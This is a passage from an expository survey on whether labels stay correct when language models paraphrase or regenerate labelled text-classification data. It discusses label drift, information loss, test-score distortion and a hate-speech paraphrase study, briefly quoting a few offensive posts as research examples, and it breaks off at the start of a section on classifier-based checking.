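# Label consistency and information loss when language models rewrite or regenerate labelled classification data

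## What a label is, and how rewriting can break it

Text classification means sorting texts into a fixed set of categories, such as film reviews into positive and negative, or messages to a bank by type of request. The program that does the sorting, a classifier, learns from labelled data, in which each text has a label naming its category. Researchers train the classifier on one part of the data, the training set, and hold back the rest, the test set, until training is finished. The classifier's measured accuracy is the share of test labels it reproduces. Language models have made it easy to reword the texts in either set or to write new ones, and researchers who do this usually keep the original labels, often without anyone checking whether they still fit.

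The makers of a dataset write annotation guidelines that define each category and explain how to handle borderline cases, and annotators use them to label each text. The gold label is the category the annotators choose or, in some fields, an official record such as a diagnosis code. Some gold labels are wrong; Chong, Hong and Manning (2022), in *Working with Label Errors in NLP*, cite estimated error rates of between 1% and 20%. Gold labels also hide disagreement. Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller (2021), in *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks*, had five crowd workers review each suspicious label in ten well-known datasets, and counted a label as wrong when fewer than three workers supported it. They estimated an average error rate of at least 3.3%. In the IMDB set of 25,000 film reviews, they counted 725 labels as wrong. Most workers agreed on the opposite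 label for only 173 of these and reached no majority for the other 552, so much of the "error" in a sentiment dataset is text on which readers differ.

Bank messages are harder still. BANKING77, which *RuleChef* (2026) uses as a benchmark, contains about 13,000 customer queries in 77 categories, several of which overlap. In *Label Errors in BANKING77*, Ying and Thomas (2022) ran two automatic error detectors over its 10,003 training messages and flagged more than 1,400, or 14%. One of them, "Can you tell me the status of my new card?", is labelled as a lost or stolen card. Removing the flagged messages raised a classifier's F1 from 0.878 to 0.920. (F1 runs from 0 to 1 and combines precision, the share of items assigned to a category that belong there, with recall, the share of the category's items that the classifier finds.) No human rechecked the flagged messages. The removal also took awkward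 messages out of the evaluation data, so some of the gain comes from an easier test.

### Why people rewrite labelled texts

The oldest reason to rewrite or generate labelled data is scarcity. Annotation takes money and time that some users of classifiers don't have. *Data Augmentation in Natural Language Processing* (Bayer, Kaufhold and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of emergency services that must sort messages during a disaster. Another reason is privacy. *Synthetic Data, Information, and Prior Knowledge* (Dale, Rodu and Baiocchi, 2026) distinguishes augmentation, which enlarges a dataset, from masking, which replaces sensitive records with artificial ones so that others can work with the data. Social-media datasets also shrink as users delete their posts, and a paraphrase can replace a post that researchers may no longer share.

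The newest reason for rewriting is that a language model may have seen a public benchmark during training and may recall the answers, so evaluators reword the questions. In *Large Reasoning Models Are (Not Yet) Multilingual Latent Reasoners* (2026), for example, Gemini-2.5-Flash paraphrased mathematics questions while the gold answers stayed the same. An automatic check rejected any paraphrase whose numbers differed from the original's. The check would miss a paraphrase that kept the numbers but changed the relation between them.

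In all these cases, a language model (the generator) receives an original text with its label (the source example) and writes a new text. Rewriting produces a new version of one source example. Regeneration starts from a category's name, a description or a few samples, so its outputs have no single source text.

### The usual assumption

Li, Ding and colleagues (2024), in *Empowering Large Language Models for Textual Data Augmentation*, state the common practice in one line. A transformation T turns the text x with label y into a new example:

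x' = T(x), y' = y.

The second equation always holds because the researcher copies the label, but the copied label may not fit the new text. Let g(x) be the label that a careful annotator would give x under the original guidelines. The researcher needs g(T(x)) = g(x). Label consistency is the share of new texts whose assigned label matches the one such an annotator would give them.

*When Distributions Shifts* (2025), which used GPT-4o-mini to paraphrase tweets, sets a stricter requirement, P(Y | X') = P(Y | X). Every label must be exactly as probable for the paraphrase X' as for the original X, so an ambiguous tweet has to stay equally ambiguous. The prompt told the model to preserve sentiment, but that is weak evidence that it did. *Backtranslation and paraphrasing in the LLM era?* (2025), which compares methods for emotion labels, treats unchanged meaning as part of the definition of a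 paraphrase.

How risky it is to assume that a label survives rewriting depends on what the label records. *Quality over Quantity* (2026), a study of coreference (which words in a text refer to the same thing), found that rewriting damaged its labels because they attach to exact words. Sentiment labels can break too, although the paper considers them and topic labels safe because they depend on the text's overall meaning. Kumar, Choudhary and Cho (2020), in *Data Augmentation Using Pre-trained Transformer Models*, give the example of a negative film review that reads "a small impact with a big movie". Swapping two words produces "a small movie with a big impact", which is positive but keeps the negative label. Hate-speech labels are even more fragile because they can depend on a single slur.

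### One bank message, three failures

Suppose a bank files stolen cards, lost cards and cards swallowed by a cash machine under separate intents. A customer writes "Someone took my card", and the gold label is "stolen". A generator rewrites this as "I no longer have my card".

If ten annotators label the new sentence and eight choose "lost", the correct label has changed but the stored one has not. This is label drift. If their votes scatter over all three intents, the rewrite has removed the detail that justified the label, and no single label is correct. This is information loss. Which of the two has occurred depends on the annotation guidelines. A rule that unexplained absences count as lost would lead annotators who had disagreed to agree on "lost", so the same rewrite would be label drift. The effect also depends on the label scheme. BANKING77 has one intent for both lost and stolen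 cards, so the same paraphrase would do less damage there.

A generator can also make a message too explicit, as in "I would like to report the theft of my bank card". All ten annotators vote "stolen", so label consistency is perfect, but customers seldom write this clearly. *Conformal Intent Classification and Clarification for Fast and Accurate Intent Recognition* (2024) describes a classifier that returns every intent it cannot rule out. For the BANKING77 message "Is my card denied anywhere?" it returned two intents, a card that does not work and a declined payment. A test set of explicit messages is easier to classify than the messages the bank receives, and checking only the labels will not reveal this.

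### What a generator can add about the label

Information theory sets a limit on rewriting. Let Y be the gold label, X the source text and X' the new text. Mutual information measures in bits how far reading a text reduces a reader's uncertainty about the label:

I(Y;X) = H(Y) − H(Y|X),

where H(Y) is the uncertainty before reading and H(Y|X) the uncertainty that remains. If the generator sees only the text, the label can influence X' only by way of X. That gives a chain, Y → X → X', and for any such chain the data-processing inequality holds:

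I(Y;X') ≤ I(Y;X).

The proof is short; Li, Sun and Deng (2026), in *An Information-Theoretic Criterion for Efficient Data Synthesis*, use it for models that train on their own output, and it carries over to labels unchanged. The chain rule splits the information in both texts together in two ways:

I(Y;X,X') = I(Y;X) + I(Y;X'|X) = I(Y;X') + I(Y;X|X').

For a reader who already has the source text, the rewrite adds nothing about the label, so I(Y;X'|X) = 0. Hence

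I(Y;X') = I(Y;X) − I(Y;X|X').

The subtracted term is the exact information loss, which is how much more someone who has read the rewrite would learn about the label from the original. Suppose messages about lost and stolen cards are equally common, and each makes clear which it is about. The text then carries one bit of information about the label. If the generator turns a fifth of the messages of each kind into "I no longer have my card", the average falls to 0.8 bits per message, and no classifier can recover the missing 0.2 bits from the new text.

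The generator's general knowledge does not lift this limit, because knowledge of English does not reveal why a particular customer wrote to the bank. Sampling many paraphrases does not lift it either, because random variation carries no information about the label. The premise does fail if the generator memorised the labelled dataset during its own training, because the original text is then not its only source of information about the label. Even when the premise holds, rewriting can make the information already in a text easier for a classifier to use. Spelling out a customer's abbreviations, for example, adds no information about the label but may well help a small classifier. *A Bayesian Framework for Information-Theoretic Probing* (2021) points out that processing noisy data often makes it more useful in practice, and proposes a measure of information, from the standpoint of a learner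 with limited data, for which the inequality does not hold.

Dale and colleagues prove a companion result for whole datasets. If the process that makes artificial samples depends only on the original sample, those samples add no Fisher information, a measure of how precisely data can pin down an unknown quantity. They compare this with repeatedly resampling the same observations, which cannot reduce the true standard error. In their account, augmentation can still help by giving a model prior knowledge. For example, adding rotated photographs encodes the belief that orientation is irrelevant.

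A label-conditioned prompt, which tells the generator what label the new text should have, escapes the limit. Li, Sun and Deng's bound for a process with an outside signal S becomes, in the present notation,

I(Y;X') ≤ I(Y;X) + I(Y;S|X).

When S is the label itself, the right-hand side equals H(Y), so the new text may determine the label completely even if the source did not. For example, "My card's gone, help" can be rewritten as "A thief has stolen my card". This may be welcome in training data, but in a test set it removes the ambiguity found in real messages, so every classifier scores higher than it would with customers.

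An ordinary paraphrase of the misfiled question about a new card keeps the wrong gold label. *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory* (2026) found source mistakes of this kind passing unchanged into later benchmarks, sometimes across many generated variants. Conditioning the rewrite on the stored label instead pulls the question towards loss or theft. The label then fits the new text, but the new text no longer means the same as the original.

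### What wrong labels do to a test score

Take a task with two classes, a model with true accuracy a, and a test set in which a share e of the labels is wrong, independently of the model's own mistakes. The model scores a point when it and the label are both right, and also when both are wrong, because with two classes two wrong answers coincide. So

measured accuracy = a(1 − e) + (1 − a)e = e + a(1 − 2e).

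With two classes and 10% of labels wrong (e = 0.10), a model that is truly right 90% of the time scores 0.81 + 0.01 = 0.82, and one that is right 80% of the time scores 0.72 + 0.02 = 0.74. The gap shrinks from 10 points to 8, and even a flawless model scores only 0.90. The better model still scores higher on average, as long as fewer than half the labels are wrong, but detecting the difference takes about twice as many test items if each model is measured on its own random sample. With 77 classes and errors spread evenly among them, the gap would be 9 points. Real errors are concentrated between similar intents, so the two-class case is the better guide there.

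Wrong test labels preserve the ranking of models if the label errors are independent of the models' mistakes, but can reverse it otherwise. Suppose 100 of 1,000 test items have wrong labels. Model A is truly right on 90% of items and its mistakes fall at random, so it scores 0.82. Model B is truly right on only 86%, but 80 of its 140 mistakes fall on the mislabelled items and match the wrong labels, so they count as correct. B also gets 840 of the 900 correctly labelled items right, which brings its score to 0.92. Rewriting can easily produce this pattern. If label drift comes from the generator misreading a text, a classifier built on the same model, or a similar one, may misread it the same way and be scored as correct.

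Evidence on how often correcting labels changes model rankings is mixed and comes mostly from image benchmarks. Northcutt and colleagues found that correction left the order of 34 models on ImageNet, a standard set of photographs, largely unchanged. On the mislabelled photographs alone, the model that ranked first under the old labels fell to 29th, and the last rose to first. That reversal is partly automatic, because a model that agrees with a wrong label necessarily disagrees with the right one. More usefully, they found that the small model ResNet-18 overtook the larger ResNet-50 once correctable errors rose from 2.9% to 9% of the test set.

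Using a later relabelling, *Hard or Mislabeled?* (Guo, 2026) estimates ImageNet's error rate at 11.1% overall and 61% among images that all 66 classifiers in one group got wrong. But correcting the ImageNet half of ImageNet-Hard, a benchmark made of such failures, moved models in the top ten by no more than two places. When *RePOPE* (2025) corrected a test of yes-or-no questions about objects in pictures, some models dropped to the bottom of the ranking. *SALUS* (2026) estimates that 37% of items are wrong in the development set of BIRD, a text benchmark for turning questions into database queries. Small leads on that set recur on BIRD's hidden test set more often than chance predicts. Labelling quirks shared by both sets could explain this, though *SALUS* allows for other explanations.

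How unevenly errors are distributed seems to matter more than how many there are. In a parallel case from answer scoring, *BERT-as-a-Judge* (Gisserot-Boukhlef, Boizard and colleagues, 2026) compared 36 language models under a rigid text-matching rule. On multiple-choice questions, the rule lowered Qwen-3 32B's accuracy by nearly 24 points but did not lower Gemma-3 4B's. Qwen-3 32B fell about 18 places in the ranking, and Gemma-3 4B rose six.

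Information loss damages a test differently, by lowering the best score any model or human expert could reach. If 20% of items become a coin toss between two labels, the ideal classifier gets the other 80% right, plus half of the coin tosses, so its accuracy is 0.80 + 0.10 = 0.90. *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory* describes items without a stable answer as acceptable for training, where noise averages out over many examples, but poor for ranking models.

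### Text augmentation before 2022

Researchers altered labelled texts automatically long before chatbots could do it. *EDA* (Wei and Zou, 2019) replaced words with synonyms, inserted synonyms at random, swapped words and deleted them. Average accuracy over five tasks rose by 3.0 points with 500 training examples and by 0.8 points with the full datasets. To check whether the labels still applied, Wei and Zou fed original and altered sentences from one dataset to a trained network and plotted its internal representations. The altered sentences lay close to their originals. This is weak evidence that the labels still applied, because a network that is insensitive to the word "not" would also place a sentence close to a copy with "not" deleted.

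*AEDA* (2021) raised the same concern, warning that deletion and substitution risk losing information, and inserted only punctuation marks. *SoftEDA* (2024) kept the four operations but softened the labels of altered texts, spreading a little probability over the other classes.

Back-translation translates a text into another language and back again. *Diversity-oriented Data Augmentation with Large Language Models* (2025) tested it on twelve datasets with a classifier built on BERT, a small language model from 2018, and found an average gain of 6.3%, compared with 6.7% for Wei and Zou's method. On CoLA, where the label records whether a sentence is grammatical, back-translation lowered accuracy from 74.6 to 70.4, probably because translation systems tend to correct bad grammar, leaving grammatical sentences labelled "ungrammatical".

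By 2020 researchers were also training GPT-2, an early generator, to write a text for a given label. *A Survey of Data Augmentation Approaches for NLP* (2021) describes one such system, in which a classifier trained on the original data kept only the candidates it assigned most confidently to the intended class. This was an early form of classifier filtering, which discards texts whose predicted label differs from the assigned one. Bayer and colleagues objected that such a filter can severely reduce variety. They instead discarded texts too far from the class's real examples in a numerical representation of meaning, and adjusted the cut-off by hand.

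Kumar and colleagues compared these approaches using ten training examples per class and generating one new text per example. They used a classifier trained on all the available data to check whether the new texts had kept their labels. The table shows the percentage that passed for SST-2 (film-review sentiment) and TREC (question types). BART is a model that fills in blanked-out passages.

| Method | Labels kept, SST-2 | Labels kept, TREC | Accuracy after training, SST-2 | Accuracy after training, TREC |
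|---|---|---|---|---|
| No augmentation | – | – | 52.9 | 48.6 |
| Back-translation | 96.7 | 94.9 | 57.5 | 66.2 |
| BART, blanked-out spans | 90.7 | 80.2 | 57.7 | 67.3 |
| GPT-2, given label and first three words | 68.3 | 60.8 | 55.4 | 54.3 |

BART kept far fewer labels than back-translation did, but the classifiers trained on its output were at least as good. Their lead was about a point or less, with standard deviations of 5 to 9 points over 15 runs, so the safer reading is that the extra label errors did no visible harm. GPT-2's results suggest that classifiers can tolerate only so many label errors. Pluščec and Šnajder (2023), in *Data Augmentation for Neural NLP*, report the same pattern for word-level edits. Random swaps and deletions improved classifiers more than synonym replacement did, even though they are less likely to leave the label intact (a probability the paper calls "safety").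 *STA* (2023) offers a plausible explanation. Its comparison found that rule-based edits kept labels well but barely varied the wording, while free generation varied the wording more but kept labels less well, and a classifier with ten examples per class has much to gain from varied wording.

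## Hate speech posts paraphrased by three language models

In *Delving into Qualitative Implications of Synthetic Data for Hate Speech Detection*, Casula, Vecellio Salto and colleagues (2024) used human annotators to check whether paraphrased posts kept their hate speech labels. Kumar and colleagues used a classifier for the same check on rewritten film reviews and questions. Three language models paraphrased posts from a standard corpus, and two annotators then labelled 3,000 of the paraphrases from scratch. Almost half of the new labels differed from the gold labels, and most of the changes were from hateful to not hateful.

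The source examples come from the Measuring Hate Speech corpus, which contains English posts from Reddit, Twitter and YouTube. Several annotators had marked each post as hateful, unclear or not hateful. To get one gold label per post, the researchers scored these marks 2, 1 and 0 and labelled a post hateful if its average exceeded 1, so a post that two annotators marked hateful and a third marked not hateful counts as hateful. The resulting dataset has 35,243 posts, of which 9,046 (26%) are labelled hateful.

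The corpus guidelines define hate speech as hostile and malicious language, motivated by bias, that targets people for their actual or perceived innate characteristics. A comment that uses slurs or derogatory language toward anyone also counts as hate speech under the guidelines, even if the target does not belong to the group the slur names. A paraphrase that replaces a single word can therefore change the label.

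The researchers used three models from 2023, Meta's Llama-2 Chat 7B and Mistral AI's Mistral 7B Instruct and Mixtral 8x7B Instruct. The prompt was "Paraphrase this text" followed by the post, with no label or instruction about tone. Each model paraphrased each of the 30,132 posts in the training set once. After the researchers removed near copies and badly formatted outputs, between 28,289 and 29,351 paraphrases remained per model.

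For the relabelling, they sampled 1,000 paraphrases per generator, half of them based on hateful posts and half on the rest. The two annotators, both experienced with hate speech and machine-written text, followed the original guidelines and could answer yes, no or unclear.

### What the annotators found

The three models behaved similarly. One post was a demand that readers stop "this queer feminist bullshit". The paraphrase was a request that they "kindly halt" conduct marked by "the blending of unconventional gender identities and feminist ideologies". It keeps the topic, the demand and arguably the hostility, but loses the crude insult, which was the clearest reason to call the post hateful.

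The annotators found faulty grammar in only 1% to 2% of the paraphrases and implausible content in 4% to 5%. But in a separate test with 125 original posts and 375 paraphrases, they distinguished the two with 88% accuracy, compared with 75% for always guessing "machine". They often recognised the paraphrases by their stiff constructions and oddly polite words.

Some outputs were refusals, lectures about respect or descriptions of the post rather than paraphrases. Casula and colleagues call these prompt failures and found them in 14% of outputs for Llama-2, 11% for Mistral and 5% for Mixtral. Their scheme treats every failure as not hateful, so failures on hateful posts add to the changed labels. Failures cannot explain most of the changes, because even if they all came from hateful posts, they would account for at most 5 percentage points of Mixtral's total and 14 of Llama-2's.

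A smaller number of labels changed in the opposite direction, often because the generator took sarcasm literally. One source post reads "I like that brown people defending their home is 'barbaric'". The ironic "I like that" and the quotation marks around "barbaric" show that the writer is complaining about racism. The paraphrase begins "It's savage, in my view, when brown people resist invaders". It replaces "barbaric" with a synonym, drops the quotation marks, and turns the ironic opening into a sincere "in my view", so it expresses the opinion that the original mocked. An automatic check for similar meaning could easily pass it, because nearly every element of the original has a counterpart in the paraphrase. Casula and colleagues attribute other changes in this direction to annotation errors or real disagreement.

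### From a balanced sample to the whole corpus

The figure of almost half comes from a sample in which half the posts were hateful, compared with about a quarter in the corpus. Hateful posts lost their labels more often, so paraphrasing the whole corpus would change a smaller share of labels.

Let h be the share of hateful posts whose label changed, and n the share of the other posts. If "almost half" means 48%, then in the balanced sample

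(h + n) / 2 = 0.48,

while the share of changed labels in the whole corpus is

0.26h + 0.74n.

The paper's text gives the total and the main direction of change, but not h and n separately. This puts the share of wrong labels in the paraphrased corpus between 25%, if only hateful posts changed (h = 0.96), and 48%, if both classes changed equally. If, for example, five in six changes affected hateful posts, h would be 0.80, n would be 0.16, and about 33% of the labels would be wrong.

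That would make the corpus unusable as a test set. A classifier that applied the guidelines perfectly to the paraphrases would match 67% of the old labels. A program that labelled every post "not hateful" would match 74%, the share of posts stored as not hateful. This program scores higher than the perfect classifier unless n is below about 2%, which is unlikely given the sarcasm cases and the annotators' disagreements. The errors are also spread unevenly, which can distort a ranking of models. In the illustration, 80% of the posts stored as hateful have a wrong label, compared with 16% of the rest.

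### How much is ordinary disagreement

The two annotators did not relabel the original posts. In the files that Casula and colleagues released, each paraphrase has a new label, but its source has only the gold label. Some of the label changes must therefore come from differences between the two annotators and the people who labelled the corpus, and would have appeared without any paraphrasing.

The agreement between the two annotators gives a rough idea of how large this part might be. Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement at chance level, was 0.70 for the hate speech label. It is calculated as

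alpha = 1 − (observed disagreement / disagreement expected by chance).

With two categories, chance disagreement is at most 50%, so an alpha of 0.70 means the pair disagreed on at most about 15% of the texts. They could well have disagreed more with the corpus annotators, because the pair worked together and shared a background.

Suppose annotators disagreed on 20% of posts. Subtracting that from the observed 48% would attribute 28 points to the paraphrasing. If disagreement is random, this underestimates the effect of paraphrasing, because a disagreement can also hide a change. With random disagreement b and true drift d, the observed share of changes is b + d(1 − 2b). For b = 0.20 and an observed share of 0.48, d is about 0.47. The realistic figure lies between 28% and 47%, since borderline posts probably both divide annotators and drift easily.

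Most label changes went from hateful to not hateful, but this is only limited evidence of real drift, because two annotators who were stricter than the crowd about what counts as hate would also have relabelled many posts that way. Having them label the originals and paraphrases together in random order would have distinguished the two explanations. Without that control, the best evidence of real drift is the wording of the paraphrases, which does not depend on the annotators' judgement.

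### Slurs and the groups they name

Casula and colleagues computed which words were most typical of the hateful class, before and after paraphrasing, for each of seven kinds of target: age, disability, gender, origin, race, religion and sexuality. In the original posts, most of the lists consist mainly of slurs and swear words. In Mixtral's paraphrases, none of the lists contain slurs. Every list includes "individual" or "individuals", and words such as "person", "woman", "homosexual" and "foolish" also appear. Under the guidelines, a slur is enough to make a post hate speech, so removing the slurs would by itself change many labels.

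All seven of Llama-2's lists contain "language" and "offensive", and several contain "derogatory" and "respectful". These words fit a comment about a post better than a paraphrase of it, which suggests that many of the model's refusals and lectures stayed in the data as examples of hate speech.

The same rewording often removed the target. The annotators recorded which groups each paraphrase mentioned, and over a third of Mixtral's texts no longer mentioned the original group. The other generators gave similar results. Over half of the posts about more than one kind of group mentioned only one kind or none after paraphrasing. For example, a post about Black women might become one about women or "individuals". This information loss also contributes to the drift in the main label, since under the guidelines an insult with no link to a group is not normally hate speech.

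Mentions of gender, race and sexuality fell more than mentions of religion and disability. Casula and colleagues suspect that safety training concentrated on the most common targets of hate. The wording of the original posts is a simpler explanation, and it fits religion at least as well. Hateful posts about religion often name the group with a neutral word such as "Muslim" or "Jewish", which a polite paraphrase can keep. In posts about gender or sexuality, the slur is often also the word that identifies the group, so removing it removes the mention of the group. This explains disability less well, because those posts also rely on slurs, but the generators could substitute clinical terms such as "intellectually impaired".

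Moderation teams want to know whether a classifier misses more hate against some groups than others. A paraphrased test set would contain fewer posts about several of the groups most often attacked, and correcting the hateful-or-not labels would not restore the lost targets.

### Safety training as a cause

Developers train chat models to avoid toxic output, and Casula and colleagues suggest that this at least partly explains why the paraphrased hateful posts were milder. A comparison of the three models supports this only modestly. Llama-2 Chat has official safeguards, while the two Mistral AI models, Mistral and Mixtral, officially have no moderation mechanism. Hateful posts lost their label slightly less often with the Mistral AI models, but the overall pattern was the same for all three. Mistral's prompt failure rate (11%) was also closer to Llama-2's (14%) than to Mixtral's (5%).

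The three models differ in size, training data and developer, so comparing them cannot isolate the effect of safety training. Knowing that a model has no official safeguard helps little, since it can still learn to write politely from the examples that teach it to follow instructions. The task itself may also lead to the removal of slurs, because someone asked to paraphrase a sentence without further guidance will usually write standard prose, which has no close synonym for a slur. Comparing a safety-trained model with its base version, which has had no safety training, on the same posts and prompts would be far more informative.

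Later experiments suggest that the prompt is also important. In 2025 Casula and Tonelli, in *On the Impact of Hate Speech Synthetic Data on Model Fairness*, generated new posts from 1,000 examples of the same corpus, this time naming the class they wanted. For each set-up they requested 50,000 hateful posts and kept at most 15,000 that a classifier also judged hateful. Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, a safety-trained model from 2024, reached the 15,000 limit when the prompt included three hateful examples. OPT, an older model without comparable safety training, produced only about 500 usable posts in one set-up where the researchers fine-tuned it with the target groups named, but reached the limit when they left the groups out. These differences suggest that safety training alone does not determine how much hateful text a model will write. A model shown examples of the register it should match also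 has a different task from one told only to paraphrase.

Other work does find that models soften text without being asked to. *Large Language Models in the Abuse Detection Pipeline* (Kath, Badhe and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research on online abuse, describes an experiment by Meguellati in which models explained toxic posts. The explanations often left out the expressions that made the posts toxic, and Meguellati needed carefully designed prompts to keep them in. Safety training therefore remains a plausible cause of label drift, but the paraphrase study cannot show how much of the drift is due to it.

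### What classifier filtering removed

Researchers usually deal with doubtful labels by filtering the data with a classifier. Casula and colleagues filtered the paraphrases with RoBERTa Large, a larger relative of BERT from 2019, trained on the original posts. This reduced the Llama-2 paraphrases from 28,289 to 20,187. Most of those removed were labelled hateful, and the hateful share fell from 26% to 2%.

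The counts in the table are approximate, calculated from the totals and rounded percentages in the thesis version of the study (Casula, 2024, *Rise and Pitfalls of Synthetic Data for Abusive Language Detection*).

| Generator | Hateful before filtering | Hateful after filtering | Hateful texts kept | Other texts kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2 Chat 7B | 7,360 | 400 | 5% | 95% |
| Mistral 7B | 7,630 | 900 | 12% | 99% |
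| Mixtral 8x7B | 7,630 | 670 | 9% | almost 100% |

The filter thus discarded about nine in ten of the paraphrases stored as hateful. Classifier error explains part of this. On unaltered posts from the corpus, the classifier's F1 for the hateful class was 0.72, roughly what one would expect if it found seven in ten hateful posts. It accepted a far smaller share of the paraphrases, so the rewording must have removed most of the cues it relied on.

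At the table's rates, the classifier would reject 50% of Llama-2's texts, 44% of Mistral's and 46% of Mixtral's in a balanced sample. These totals are close to the human "almost half", but the classifier and the annotators cannot have objected to exactly the same texts. The classifier accepted nearly every Mistral and Mixtral paraphrase stored as not hateful, presumably including most of those in which sarcasm had become sincere, while the annotators found a number of changes among these paraphrases. If the totals match, the classifier must also have rejected some paraphrases of hateful posts that people still considered hateful. A classifier that relies on slurs would make both mistakes.

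Filtering therefore made the labels match the texts better but removed almost the entire class of interest. An earlier rewriting study by the same group avoided much of this loss by generating many candidates for each post.

### Why unfiltered paraphrases helped on other test sets

The researchers then trained classifiers on the paraphrases alone and tested them on three sets of original, human-labelled data. The first came from the same corpus. The second, Multi-Domain Agreement, consists of tweets on three topics, labelled for offensive language, a broader category than hate speech. The third, HateCheck, contains short sentences constructed to probe particular weaknesses of hate speech classifiers. The scores below are RoBERTa Large's macro-F1 (the average of the F1 scores for hateful and other texts) over five runs.

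| Training data | Same corpus | Multi-Domain Agreement | HateCheck |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original posts | 0.811 | 0.507 | 0.386 |
| Original posts with word-level edits | 0.813 | 0.531 | 0.405 |
| Llama-2, unfiltered | 0.769 | 0.675 | 0.603 |
| Mistral, unfiltered | 0.772 | 0.684 | 0.665 |
| Mixtral, unfiltered | 0.754 | 0.687 | 0.665 |
| Llama-2, filtered | 0.805 | 0.539 | 0.346 |
| Mistral, filtered | 0.808 | 0.526 | 0.371 |
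| Mixtral, filtered | 0.802 | 0.525 | 0.364 |

Training on unfiltered paraphrases lowered scores by 4 to 6 points on the corpus's own test set and raised them by 17 to 28 points on the other two. Two smaller classifiers, RoBERTa Base and DeBERTa Base, showed the same pattern. The word-level edits, which Casula made with Wei and Zou's 2019 method, produced only a small part of the gain, so random noise in the wording does not explain the gain from paraphrasing.

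Filtering keeps only texts for which the classifier trained on original posts predicts the assigned label. A new classifier trained on those texts learns to reproduce the old one's predictions and scores close to it on all three tests. Even with only about 400 hateful examples from Llama-2, the new classifier reached an F1 of 0.715 for the hateful class on the corpus's test set, compared with 0.718 when trained on the original posts. A few hundred examples would be enough if identifying the class depends heavily on a short list of slurs.

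Casula and colleagues suggest that the unfiltered gains come from the generators' more varied wording, which helps a classifier cope with unfamiliar data. The loss of slurs probably matters as well. Training on the original posts rewards a classifier for spotting slurs, but many hateful sentences in HateCheck contain none. When the slurs are gone, the classifier has to find other signs of hostility. It may also call more texts hateful, which would help on Multi-Domain Agreement because its category is broader. Calling more texts hateful cannot fully explain the HateCheck gains, however. About 69% of HateCheck's sentences are hateful, so a program that always answered "hateful" would get a macro-F1 of only 0.41, well below the 0.60 to 0.67 in the table.

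By the annotators' standard, the stored labels behind these gains were almost useless for telling whether a paraphrase was hate speech. In the illustration above, with h at 0.80 and n at 0.16, 20% of the paraphrases stored as hateful are still hateful, and 16% of those stored as not hateful have become hateful. Leaving aside texts marked unclear, the gap between these two shares always equals 1 − (h + n). It is 4 points if 48% of the labels changed and 10 points if 45% did, whatever the individual values of h and n. A classifier trained on such labels still reached 0.75 to 0.77 on real posts.

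The most likely explanation is that the stored labels still correctly record whether each text was derived from a hateful post, and the paraphrases keep traces of that origin, such as "ignorant", "promiscuous" or a general tone of disapproval. A classifier that learns these traces will recognise many real hateful posts, because those posts express the same attitudes in rougher language. In the notation of section one, X' still carries a good deal of information about the gold label Y, although g(X'), the label an annotator would now give, has often changed. The damage to the main label was therefore more drift than information loss, but the paraphrases clearly lost information about the targeted groups.

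A classifier's good performance is therefore no evidence that its training labels are correct, because it requires only that the labels correlate with features that are useful on the test data. An average test score can also hide new faults. Casula and colleagues warn that a classifier may learn to treat ordinary words such as "woman" or "homosexual" as signs of hate, and then flag harmless posts by or about the people it should protect.

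The released annotations could be used to test directly whether the gains come only from varied wording. One could train one classifier on the 3,000 paraphrases with the stored labels and another on the same texts with the corrected labels, then compare them on the three test sets. If the classifier trained on the stored labels did better on the outside sets, the gains would come partly from the origin of the texts.

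For practical use, mixing paraphrases with the original posts was safer than training on paraphrases alone. DeBERTa Base trained on the originals plus Mixtral's unfiltered paraphrases scored 0.797 on the corpus's own test set, compared with 0.809 for originals alone and 0.710 for paraphrases alone. On HateCheck, the mixture scored 0.574, which preserved most of the gain from originals alone (0.347) to paraphrases alone (0.638). On Multi-Domain Agreement, it preserved less than a third of the corresponding gain.

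### Synthetic hate speech since 2024

Some of the larger collections of machine-written hate speech published since then do not use inherited labels. *HATEBENCH* (Shen, Wu and colleagues, 2025) collected 7,838 texts from six language models about 34 identity groups, and three people labelled them after generation. This requires the annotation work that paraphrasing is meant to save, but the labels describe the generated texts themselves.

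*PersonaHate* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) does the same on a larger scale, with automatic judges. Eight models wrote short monologues expressing positive or negative views of the same 34 groups. Six judges, four language models and two moderation tools, then voted on each of the 791,283 usable texts. A text counted as hateful if at least four judges voted that it was, and only 13.9% met that threshold. The rate was about 4% for GPT-4o-mini, Claude 3 Haiku and Gemini 2.5 Flash, and between 15% and 19% for the five open models.

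Judging by these rates, the requested content would have been a poor label. Half of the prompts asked for negative views. Llama-3.1-8B answered 99% of its prompts and had the highest hateful rate, 18.7%, so at most 38% of its negative monologues were hate speech according to the judges. Labelling every response to a negative prompt "hateful" would have been wrong most of the time, and even more often with the commercial models.

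The judges' labels may also be wrong or biased. Zhang and colleagues had three people check each of 400 texts, and the majority agreed with the automatic label on 87% of them. Agreement was 98% on the 281 texts where all three people chose the same label, but only about 61% on the other 119. All four language models on the panel had also written some of the texts they judged. Kath and colleagues add that some safety-trained models tend to label texts as abusive when human annotators do not, which would make a panel of such models overestimate how much hate a paraphrase retains.

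The collection works well as training data. A DeBERTa classifier trained on a balanced selection of 67,452 texts averaged an F1 of 0.78 over four benchmarks, three of which consist of human-written text. Zhang and colleagues still advise against replacing human-written test sets with their collection, because generated text cannot fully reproduce the norms and context of real platforms.

This evidence doesn't show how often a current model changes the label when it paraphrases a hateful post. HATEBENCH and *PersonaHate* contain new texts, which have no source examples to compare them with. *LLM in the Loop* (2025) rewrites existing posts, but with the aim of removing the hatefulness. Work outside hate speech often uses automatic judges, as *Label-Consistent Data Generation for Aspect-Based Sentiment Analysis Using LLM Agents* (2026) did with 1,800 generated examples per method. As of December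 2026, no published study appears to have had people relabel hate speech paraphrases from a 2025 or 2026 model. The figure of almost half therefore applies to three models from 2023 and a prompt that didn't mention tone. Newer models may be better at preserving an ironic or hostile tone when asked to, or may soften it more if the prompt doesn't mention it.

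## Checking rewritten labels with a classifier or a second model

Relabelling rewrites by hand takes much of the time that rewriting should save, so most researchers automate the check. Some train a classifier on the source examples, and others ask a language model to label each new text. Either check removes many wrong labels, but it also discards good texts and cannot detect the checker's own errors.

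### A classifier as the checker

Casula, Leonardelli and Tonelli (2024), in *Don’t Augment, Rewrite?*, tested whether rewritten posts could replace collections of abusive posts that researchers may no longer share. They used 2,161 training tweets from Multi-Domain Agreement and 3,013 training posts from the Measuring Hate Speech corpus. The tweets were chosen to include both clear cases and cases on which annotators disagreed.

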